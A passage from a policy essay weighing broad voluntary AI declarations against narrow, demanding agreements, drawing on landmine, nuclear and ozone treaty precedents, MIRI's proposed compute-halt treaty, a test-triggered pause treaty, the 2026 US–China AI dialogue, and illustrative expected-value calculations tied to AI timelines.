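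Companies have used voluntary agreements in a similar way. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom about California's next attempt at a law, suggesting that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 a month later.

In all these cases the official or company already had another reason to resist. France and Germany wanted to protect their own AI start-ups, Britain wanted to attract investment, and OpenAI wanted to avoid a different rulebook in every state. The voluntary text gave them a respectable argument, but they would probably have found another. The text may have had more effect on timing. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models how activists, companies and regulators respond to one another. In that model, the possibility of self-regulation saves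 administrative costs but causes delays. A two-year delay matters more for frontier AI than for most of what governments regulate.

There is a serious case for preferring voluntary commitments to regulation, at least when nobody understands a technology well enough to regulate it. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han and Lenaerts (2021) modelled a short race between AI developers who could choose whether to promise to act safely. Other developers or an institution punished those who broke their promises. The promises led to socially beneficial outcomes in every scenario they considered. The companies that signed in Seoul did not agree to be punished for breaking theirs, so the result gives officials no reason to treat those promises as a substitute for law.

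Legislators in California and New York did not settle for disclosure, even though the companies already offered it. Both legislatures passed bans on releasing dangerous models after the Seoul promises, and New York's did so when most of the signatories had already published frameworks. The governors then removed or blocked the bans, under heavy lobbying from the industry. The frameworks made disclosure an easy compromise once a governor had refused more, but they do not seem to have caused the refusals.

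### Campaigners' time and standing

Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes dissuaded activists as well as voters. Kim and colleagues did not test the finding about activists, and noted that their results provide little evidence on whether company promises lead activists to campaign against individual firms instead of for regulation.

Advocates can't spend the same time on two texts, but some of the work on one carries over to the other. PauseAI UK, which wanted a law from the start, used a voluntary text that others had negotiated to get publicity for its open letter about Google.

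Organisations that help to write a weak text probably find it harder than others to criticise it afterwards. They need good relations with the officials and companies involved, and publicly calling the text inadequate could lose them their place at the next negotiation. Organisations can avoid some of this by having different people negotiate the text and criticise it.

### How a weak text can prepare for a law

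People who favour broad texts argue that weak texts help stronger rules pass later. In their view, a weak text gives later lawmakers agreed terms and offices with trained staff. It also makes it harder for companies to call a rule impossible, just as the published frameworks made it harder for them to say this of SB 53.

Swiss campaigners tried something similar with a text about business in general. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, are not binding on companies. Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer (2022), in *Public demand for extraterritorial environmental and social public goods provision*, describe how Swiss citizens' groups sought a strict and binding version through a constitutional amendment. In November 2020 just over half of voters supported the amendment, but it failed because most cantons rejected it. A milder law that parliament had prepared as an alternative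 then took effect. The weak international text gave campaigners a basis for their proposal, but the weak national law may have helped defeat it.

In AI, the main example is the safety institutes, which Brookings called the most concrete outcome of the process that began at Bletchley. It counted seven countries that had set one up by autumn 2024 (Britain, the United States, South Korea, Canada, Japan, Singapore and France), although some were then little more than an announcement.

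The institutes are not regulators. The American one signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models, and the British one also depends on companies' consent. A developer can refuse access or grant it late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The EU's AI Office, which cooperates with the institutes, has legal powers, but they come from the AI Act.

The Bletchley Declaration also deserves less credit for the institutes than it usually gets. Britain's grew out of a taskforce the government had started months before the summit, and Rishi Sunak announced the institute a week before governments endorsed the declaration. The United States announced its own on the summit's first day. Preparing for the summit probably encouraged both governments to have something to announce, but the declaration's wording cannot have caused either decision. The later institutes are better evidence that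 summit texts can help create such bodies, since governments meeting in Seoul had by then backed a network of them.

Since then, both founding governments have changed their institutes' names and priorities, and the network has changed its name too.

| | Original name | Later name | Change of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Safety Institute (2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | More work on crime and national security, none on bias or free speech |
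| United States | AI Safety Institute (2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | Main contact for companies on voluntary testing; also meant to resist burdensome foreign regulation |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | Concentrates on the science of testing |

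Much of the technical work survived, and both national bodies still study whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. For anyone worried mainly about catastrophe, the British change may have been an improvement. But no law protected the institutes' original purpose, so a new government could change it by announcement. The American office, which supporters had seen as a step towards regulation, was given the task of opposing some regulation.

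Britain came closest to completing the sequence that supporters of weak texts hope for. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour government, said he would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into law and make the institute independent of ministers. No such bill appeared in 2025. The delay followed Donald Trump's return to office, and ministers reportedly did not want to diverge from Washington. The voluntary agreements had provided the content of a law and an office to help apply it, but they did not make the government willing to pass it.

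### Wording that leaves room for a law

A weak text is most likely to displace a stronger rule when that rule has a realistic chance of passing and the people deciding on it would welcome an excuse to avoid its burdens. The risk grows if every important company has signed the text and if readers overestimate what the signatures achieve. A declaration could do real damage a month before a close vote on an AI bill, particularly if a minister can present it as the alternative, but it displaces little in a year when no parliament is considering such a bill.

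Drafters can reduce the risk by stating plainly how little the text does. In the carbon-tax experiments, explaining that the mild policy had only a small effect was enough to restore support for the tax. An AI text could include a sentence such as "These tests cannot show that a model is safe, and they are not a substitute for legislation." Similarly, if companies promise to test for three dangers out of ten, the text should mention the other seven so that readers do not take three as the standard.

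It would also help to specify what will happen if the promise fails. The British government's test of February 2024 rightly linked voluntary compliance to legislation, but it was too vague for anyone to tell when the companies had failed it. A government could instead announce that it will introduce a bill if any signatory has not published a safety framework by a certain date. Several Seoul signatories missed the Paris deadline, so a condition like that would have taken effect at once.

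Such sentences may deter some signatories, since some companies sign voluntary texts in the hope of avoiding a law. Negotiators can still propose them and see who objects. If a company promises to test its models but refuses to sign a statement that legislation may also be necessary, officials should be more reluctant to accept its promise as a reason to delay legislation.

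## Small groups with demanding commitments

Drafters who insist on sentences like these will lose some signatories, so they need to know which ones are essential. People who favour small groups think few are. Only a few states host frontier developers or control the supply of advanced chips, and an agreement among those states could cover most of the dangerous activity. Others could join later, as in sequential construction.

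A small group with demanding commitments can work only if the dangerous activity is concentrated in a few places whose governments are willing to restrain it. These governments must also catch and punish cheating among themselves, which matters more as the duties become heavier. And the activity they stop must not start again in states outside the agreement.

### Coverage and leakage

In climate economics, coverage is the share of emissions that an agreement's members produce. Leakage is pollution that moves to other countries when the members cut theirs. Suppose the members of an AI agreement carry out a share *s* of the dangerous activity and cut it by a fraction *c*, and a fraction *l* of what they cut reappears elsewhere. The total then falls by

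*s* × *c* × (1 − *l*).

A weak text that covers the whole world and cuts a dangerous activity by 5% reduces the total by 5%. A strict agreement that covers 80% of the activity, halves that portion and loses a quarter of the cut to leakage reduces the total by 30%. The strict agreement achieves the larger reduction until leakage reaches 87.5%. But if its members do none of the activity, strict terms make no difference.

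AI development is concentrated enough to make an agreement among a small group of countries plausible. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, with a few exceptions such as Mistral in France. Chip production is also concentrated, but in other countries. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features, and South Korean firms make much of the memory those chips need. A pact between the United States and China would therefore need help from several other governments to control the chip supply.

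Leakage already occurs in the chip trade. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules because Chinese companies could use advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt. Computing moved abroad in this case because the United States was trying to hold back China. The two countries could close such routes together if both wanted to stop the same activity, but the case shows how readily developers use chips in countries that have no leading developer of their own.

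The formula suits harms that add up, such as fraud or routine cyberattacks. A small group mainly delays the risk of a catastrophe that a single developer could cause, until the most advanced developer outside the group reaches the point where the members stopped.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries made a pact without enforcement elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably overtake them in a couple of years. These estimates are rough, and in September 2026 President Trump put the American lead over China at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Developers outside a pause might also take longer to catch up than their present lag suggests, because they now rely partly on models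 and methods that the leaders publish, or less time if researchers and chips move to them.

### How campaigners banned landmines without the great powers

The Mine Ban Treaty is the usual example of a strong agreement that succeeded because its supporters stopped waiting for every country to agree. It began in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members failed to open negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026. In 1995 and 1996, the members reviewed their rules on mines. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. Because decisions required consensus, the members agreed only to restrictions. For example, mines had to be detectable and many had to destroy themselves after a time, but governments could delay meeting some of these requirements for nine years.

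Canada then invited governments that supported a ban to a meeting in Ottawa in October 1996. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by asking them to come back and sign a treaty by December 1997. Austria wrote the first drafts, and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and other groups, helped recruit governments and criticised weak wording.

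The final talks took place in Oslo under a rule that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and the option of a nine-year delay, among other changes. The other states refused, and the United States did not join. In a consensus forum, it could have blocked the text until it got those changes.

In December 1997, 122 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Members may not use, make, transfer or stockpile anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, although they can ask for more time for clearance. The treaty required real changes from members such as Italy, Britain and France, which had produced and used mines. Members have together destroyed more than 50 million mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

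Some states outside the treaty also changed their behavior. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost stopped, and Egypt and Israel are among the states that ended production without joining. The political scientist Adam Bower argued in a 2017 book that treaties made without the great powers can still change what those powers consider acceptable. The United States best supports his view. It has hardly used these mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 President Obama ruled out using them anywhere except Korea.

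It is hard to credit the treaty with all of this, because the United States stopped exporting such mines in 1992, five years before anyone signed. The same public revulsion may have caused both the treaty and the American restraint. American policy has also changed with elections. Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020 and Biden restored them in 2022, but in 2024 Biden approved sending anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. Russia, which never signed the treaty, has laid mines in Ukraine on a huge scale and shows no sign of having felt bound by it.

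Russia's conduct then led some members to leave the treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave the required six months' notice, and all five had left by the end of February 2026. They said they needed every available means of defending their borders. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text does not provide for suspension. About 160 states remain members. The ban worked for years among governments that did not expect to need mines, but several of those most exposed to an armed non-member left when the danger grew.

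### Why the nuclear ban has not removed a weapon

Campaigners against nuclear weapons tried to repeat this success. In July 2017, 122 states voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Its terms are as strong as any disarmament treaty's, since members promise never to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another state station such weapons on their territory. The treaty took effect in 2021, and more than seventy states have joined.

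All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the negotiations, as did almost all the US allies that rely on its nuclear protection. The Netherlands attended and cast the only vote against. The United States, Britain and France said they did not intend ever to join.

No state has given up a warhead because of the treaty, so *s* in the formula is zero. Nearly all its members had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, so even for them the main prohibition is shallow. South Africa, a member, dismantled its small arsenal around 1990. The treaty did add some duties, such as helping victims of nuclear tests and refusing to host another country's weapons.

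Supporters reply that they want to make nuclear weapons shameful, which may take decades, and they point to investors who now avoid companies that build them. The landmine example gives them some reason for hope, but generals could replace anti-personnel mines with other weapons, whereas nuclear powers treat their arsenals as the basis of their security. So far there is little evidence that the ban has changed any nuclear power's behavior.

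In 1963 three nuclear-armed states, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They negotiated the treaty in less than two weeks and then opened it to other countries.

| | Atmospheric test ban (1963) | Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Nuclear ban (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members that had been doing what it forbids | The three states that drafted it | Dozens, including several large producers | None when they joined |
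| Important outsiders | France and China | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | All nine nuclear-armed states |
| Main change by members | Moved their tests underground | Destroyed stocks, stopped use and production | Very little beyond earlier promises |
| Conduct of outsiders | Tested in the atmosphere until 1974 (France) and 1980 (China) | Some ended exports or production, while Russia used mines widely | Kept their weapons |

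The 1963 treaty greatly reduced fallout, even though two nuclear powers ignored it, because the three that signed had carried out nearly all the tests. It did not slow the arms race much. All three continued testing underground, which the treaty allowed. Activity can shift to whatever a narrow ban leaves legal, as well as to other countries.

The three treaties show the difference between states that are willing to accept an agreement's terms and states without which it cannot prevent the harm. Landmines do most of their damage where they are laid, so each state that gives them up makes some place safer, and no single state was necessary. Nuclear disarmament is different because it cannot happen unless the nuclear powers take part.

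Which countries an AI agreement needs depends on the harm it addresses. A dozen countries could require developers to test whether their models help people commit fraud, and those countries' citizens would benefit even if China stayed out. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, one of the proposed red lines, needs the nine states that have such weapons, while the other 180 or so would have nothing to change. A halt to superintelligence needs at least the United States and China.

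### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) designed their draft treaty around those two governments. It limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model from January 2025, which took about four times as much.

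To enforce these limits, inspectors would have to know where the chips are. Intelligence services and police in the member states would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. No one could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips in those facilities until engineers could build reliable controls into the chips.

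The cap of 16 chips makes sense given the two thresholds. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of that size needs about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A cheater with one hidden cluster could train small models without permission but would struggle to train a large one.

The treaty would also restrict research, which is its most controversial part. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could do with 10²² FLOP what takes 10²⁴ today, and so avoid the monitoring. A limit on computing alone would let AI progress continue through better algorithms, much as the 1963 test ban let weapons development continue through underground tests. The treaty would therefore prohibit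 research that makes general-purpose models more capable or verification harder. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. The council could add other powerful states, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the terms, so that it can act quickly. Ordinary members could join without a veto, which avoids the problem Bearce and colleagues suspected at the World Trade Organization.

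Scher and colleagues insist that a halt to superintelligence must extend to every country, so a coalition of only some countries would have to enforce it on the rest. They claim that a coalition led by the United States and China, if both were worried enough, could bring in or suppress every other developer. It would offer security and access to AI infrastructure to states that joined, and use export controls and sanctions against states that refused. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" AI development in those states by other means, a phrase broad enough to include sabotage or force.

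Neither the United States nor China could easily force the other to comply, so the main penalty for cheating would be that the other side resumed development too. In the tariff model of Downs and colleagues, the threat to suspend a treaty works because the injured party can make the cheater worse off in later rounds. But a state that secretly built a superintelligence might gain an advantage that no later penalty could undo, or lose control of it and harm everyone. Each side would have to catch the other cheating before it built one, which is why so much of the draft concerns verification.

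Open defiance is harder to deal with. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, a country that left might have enough computing power to make rapid progress before the others could stop it. Scher and colleagues considered having all countries dismantle their chips and chip factories, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep using existing AI models, and said they were optimistic that monitoring and a firm will to enforce the treaty would be enough.

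They also answer the objection that their plan would give governments dangerous powers of surveillance. They accept that officials could abuse some of its tools but argue that the present course is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared international control as safeguards. This reply is strongest for readers who already think superintelligence is near, because anyone who doubts that would see the surveillance as certain and the benefit as speculative.

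Scher and colleagues expect the missing political will to appear once leaders understand the danger, because even a 10% chance of human extinction should be intolerable. Understanding the danger may not be enough, however. They quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong, yet Amodei runs a frontier developer. They would say that he is caught in a race no company can leave on its own, and that a treaty is meant to solve that problem. But a government that believes it is winning the race has less reason to want a way out, and Trump says the United States is winning.

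Even the advocates of this very deep agreement would start with shallow steps, since their stages towards the full treaty begin with transparency and measures to build trust. Unlike supporters of broad declarations, they care much more about who takes those steps than about how many do.

### A pause that depends on test results

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty that would restrain developers less at the start. Two of the three authors work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit. If a developer used more than a certain amount of training computation, auditors would examine its models, protection against theft and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable.

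| | MIRI's halt | Conditional treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the threshold | Prohibited above 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed, under strict oversight |
| What stops a developer | The size of the training run | A finding that the risks are unacceptable |
| Who is in charge | A council that starts with the United States and China | A network of national AI safety institutes |
| Hardest technical task | Finding the chips and checking their use | Testing whether a model is dangerous |

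The conditional design could be easier to accept, because governments that disagree about the danger can sign the same text. An official who thinks the fears are exaggerated should expect the pause never to happen, while one who shares them should expect it soon. As with the red-lines campaign, though, the governments will disagree again when somebody has to decide what counts as unacceptable.

Choosing the threshold is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found suggested limits from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. A treaty might cover hundreds of developers or only a few, depending on the limit. Most proposals call for regular revision, because better algorithms make any fixed limit less strict over time.

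The tests are a bigger weakness. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can alter a model's result, and nobody can foresee every way a model might do harm. Scholefield and colleagues also report the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that cannot answer difficult biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them would not necessarily help an amateur build a weapon. A high score therefore leaves officials unsure whether to act.

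Righetti would start from the evidence that would convince a sceptical minister and design tests to produce it, such as a controlled trial of whether amateurs do better with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote several of the proposals under review, would instead make developers prove that a model is safe. Weak tests will lead to few pauses if the auditors have to prove danger. Requiring developers to prove safety turns the conditional treaty into a halt in practice if no existing test can provide that proof.

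Scholefield and colleagues accept that tests cannot certify a model as safe, which is one reason to audit security and management as well. They want a structure that can change as research improves. Enforcement is harder to reconcile with how the institutes have changed. The American and British institutes would need new legal powers from their governments to order a pause, and the US government, which now wants its institute to resist burdensome foreign regulation, would first have to reverse its position.

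### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States, the pair of countries with the largest share of frontier AI, are already talking. Their officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in September 2026, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*. The session was led by the finance officials who also lead the trade talks, Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent. Days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

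*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Neither government promised to limit anything, and Trump told reporters the same weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

A channel for incidents could still be useful. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's power grid, the first country's government would need a way to show that it had not ordered an attack. Both sides would gain from avoiding that misunderstanding, so the arrangement needs less enforcement than a halt would. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who would answer at each end. In the same article, Kyle Chan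 of Brookings called an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Officials and commentators had larger ambitions for the session due in November. Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A Chinese state-media commentary account, in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* [What will China and the US discuss in November's AI dialogue?], described a more specific agenda that included a shared definition of serious risk and rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if it does not. Rules like these would give each government specific duties under the channel, and others could see if it broke them.

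Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on keeping humans in control of military AI. He was imprecise about the scope, speaking first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks mentions the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). In the Chinese account, Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

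If Bessent is right, the understanding goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* [An algorithm must not decide over life and death], on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, raised the question of what the new promise would require. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or only approve an operation once and leave the rest to machines. The second reading would probably change little, since no major power is known to let software start a war.

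The leaders' meeting was separate from the expert dialogue. The two governments had set the dialogue's next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese *United Daily News*, but there seems to be no public account yet of whether it took place or what came of it. So far the process has produced a plan for a communication channel and an unwritten understanding about weapons. Nothing the two governments have published would require either of them to stop, delay or even test a model.

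Two governments can avoid the delays of a ninety-country summit, but each still has a veto. A halt would require both the United States and China, and at present neither is willing to join one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

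## When each strategy pays, and how to draft a text that can be tightened

The United States and China are both unwilling to halt AI development, and the declarations that ninety countries will endorse ask for almost nothing. Some lawyers recommend a middle course. Governments first agree on a framework convention, a general treaty that sets out aims, broad duties and a way of making decisions, and later add exact duties in separate treaties called protocols. They have used this approach mainly for the environment (Matz-Lück, 2009, *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*).

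Scholefield and colleagues describe several versions for AI. Maas and Villalobos favour a framework convention because a separate treaty on each issue could leave governments with a patchwork of rules. Cass-Beggs and others have listed nine protocols that could follow one. The Council of Europe has had a framework convention on AI since 2024, although it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2026, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* cited the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol as references for AI, but the ozone treaties are the more encouraging precedent.

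### How governments tightened the ozone treaties

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. By the 1980s scientists suspected that CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and cooperation but did not limit any chemicals. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica.

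| Agreed at | Limit on rich countries' consumption of the main CFCs |
|---|---|
| Vienna, 1985 | None |
| Montreal, 1987 | 1986 level from mid-1989, 80% of it from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
| London, 1990 | Zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Zero from 1996, with a few exemptions |

Every state has ratified the ozone treaties, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2018).

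Economists disagree about whether the Montreal limits required much at first. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of preferences explained most of the variation in countries' cuts in the late 1980s. They concluded that each country had cut about as much as suited its own interests, and that the treaty might be "more symbolic" than cooperative.

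Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that a later version of this analysis relied largely on estimated emissions, which overstated the cuts. When he used the figures that countries had reported to the United Nations, he could no longer find the simple relationship between income and cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009) replied in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* that governments at the time had only those estimates. That may justify using the estimates to model governments' decisions, but it does not make them an accurate record of emissions.

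*The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) estimated how CFC production rose with income in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988, and projected that without the protocol production would have tripled over the next fifty years. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that governments would have ignored the new evidence about ozone. The first limits may have been shallow for rich countries that were already cutting back, but the complete phase-out was deep, since it seems unlikely that every country would have given up CFCs on its own.

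Advocates of wide support can cite the Montreal Protocol as a weak text that was tightened within three years, if its original limits were shallow. If those limits were deep, only the Vienna Convention was weak, and advocates of stronger commitments can cite the protocol as a strong text that took effect with relatively few members.

### Why the ozone limits tightened so quickly

Evidence for stricter limits came at the right time. Talbot's *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol* recounts that within a month of the signing, researchers had firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine from CFCs. In March 1988, a NASA-sponsored panel reported winter ozone losses of more than 6% over Alaska and Scandinavia. Scientists also calculated that atmospheric chlorine would triple by 2050 even with full compliance with the 1987 limits.

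DuPont and Allied Signal were developing substitutes for CFCs. These were expensive (about $3 a pound for one refrigerant, against $0.50 for the CFC it could replace), but they would have a large market once governments banned the old chemicals. China and India refused to join without money and technical help, and the members agreed in London to set up a fund.

The drafters had also prepared for this by scheduling a review for 1990 and at least every four years after that. UNEP's *Article 2*, the original text of the control measures, allowed members to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covered. If they failed to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided it accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. The new limits bound all members after six months, including those who had voted against them, and no parliament had to ratify them. Members agreed on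 the London limits on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991. The controls on two more chemicals needed an amendment that states had to ratify, which took until August 1992.

As a further safeguard, the 50% cut would take effect automatically unless two thirds of the members, representing two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. Under most voting rules a reluctant minority can block stricter terms, but here opponents would have needed a large majority.

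### Why climate took longer

In the 1992 climate convention, rich countries accepted only an "aim" of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. They also had to report on their policies, and the members would review at their first meeting whether these commitments were enough. In 1995 the members decided they were not, and in 1997 they adopted binding limits in Kyoto. On paper, governments had tightened the climate convention as fast as the Vienna convention.

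The Kyoto Protocol took effect only in 2005, without the United States. Its members adopted a second round of limits in 2012, but these needed ratification and did not come into force until 31 December 2020, the day they expired. By then governments had moved to the Paris Agreement of 2015, under which each country sets its own target. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990.

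Bodansky and Diringer's *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (2010) suggested that governments made the climate rules legally binding too quickly, before they trusted one another or had serious policies at home. The convention's division between developed and developing countries also proved rigid, even as China's emissions grew. But the ozone negotiators had moved just as fast, so speed cannot be the whole explanation. The world economy ran mostly on fossil fuels, whereas CFCs had a limited number of uses. *What international environmental negotiations reveal about the state of the world*, from the French think tank IDDRI, describes the ozone model as replacing technologies in particular sectors and compensating those who lose most.

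Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but governments expect much of their future growth and military strength to depend on it, as they do with fossil fuels. No company yet sells a substitute that does the same work without the danger. If one developer learned to control its models much better than its rivals could, it would have the same reason DuPont had to support a strict rule. Evidence is also harder to agree on for AI than for ozone, which satellites can measure, because no test can show that a model is safe.

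### A rough comparison

Invented numbers can show how the choice depends on the chance of tightening. Suppose a deep agreement covering all the dangerous activity would be worth 100 units. A broad text has an 80% chance of passing, does one unit of good at once, and later leads to the deep agreement with probability *e*. Its expected value is

0.8 × (1 + 100*e*).

A narrow deal has an 8% chance of passing but would cover 70% of the activity, so its expected coverage is 0.08 × 70% = 5.6%.

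The broad text matches the narrow deal when *e* is 6%. If *e* is 2%, the broad text is worth 2.4, less than half as much as the narrow deal. The break-even value of *e* also depends on the narrow deal's chance of passing. It falls to 0.75% if that chance is 2% and rises to 16.5% if the chance is 20%. People who disagree about strategy may therefore agree about entrapment and differ only on whether Washington and Beijing could ever make a deal.

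An organisation deciding where to put its staff has to choose between the broad text and the narrow deal. If it is only asked to endorse the broad text, it can keep working for the narrow deal, so it should ask whether the text makes that deal less likely. Suppose the text, if passed, halves the deal's chance from 8% to 4%. The expected loss is 2.8 if the text passes, or 0.8 × 2.8 = 2.24 after allowing for the 20% chance that it fails.

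| Chance that the broad text leads to a deep agreement | Value of the broad text | Value if it also halves the narrow deal's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | −1.44 |
| 2% | 2.40 | 0.16 |
| 6% | 5.60 | 3.36 |
| 10% | 8.80 | 6.56 |

At 2%, displacement cancels nearly all of the benefit. More generally, a broad text that reduces the narrow deal's chance by a fraction *f* is worth having only when 1 + 100*e* is greater than 5.6*f*. The experiments on voluntary promises suggest that *f* is often close to zero, in which case almost any broad text helps a little. *f* could even be negative, if the broad text gives the two governments a definition or testing method that they use in their own deal.

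The model is too generous to the narrow deal if a single developer outside it could cause the catastrophe.

### How much time there is

The value of *e* depends on whether the tightening comes before the harm. The ozone treaties took five years to go from no limits to an agreed phase-out. The eastern Europeans waited fifteen years after 1989 to join the European Union, and free elections came about fifteen years after the Helsinki Final Act.

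AI has been developing much faster than that. The evaluator METR rates a model by the longest tasks it can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers its measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that a stricter version of the measure was doubling every 4.2 months. These tests use well-defined tasks, so they don't show when AI will become capable of causing a catastrophe.

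Forecasts of the larger milestones differ by decades. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave about a 60% chance that an AI system would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, The Decoder reported. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that such a system arrives this century. Its definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that its median expert is probably underestimating progress.

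Suppose governments sign a broad text at the Geneva summit in mid-2027, and that one such text in ten eventually leads to a deep agreement. Suppose also that the deep agreement is equally likely to come at any time from five to fifteen years after the signing, and that it is worthless if it comes after the danger does.

| Danger arrives in the middle of | *e* | Value of the broad text |
|---|---|---|
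| 2028 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 2032 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 2035 | 3% | 3.2 |
| 2038 | 6% | 5.6 |
| 2050 | 10% | 8.8 |

On these assumptions, the broad text is as good as the narrow deal only if the danger is at least eleven years away. Someone who thinks the danger is equally likely to arrive in 2032 or 2050 should average the values of *e* for those two years, which gives 5% and makes the broad text worth 4.8. Using the average date, 2041, would give 9% and greatly overstate the broad text's value.

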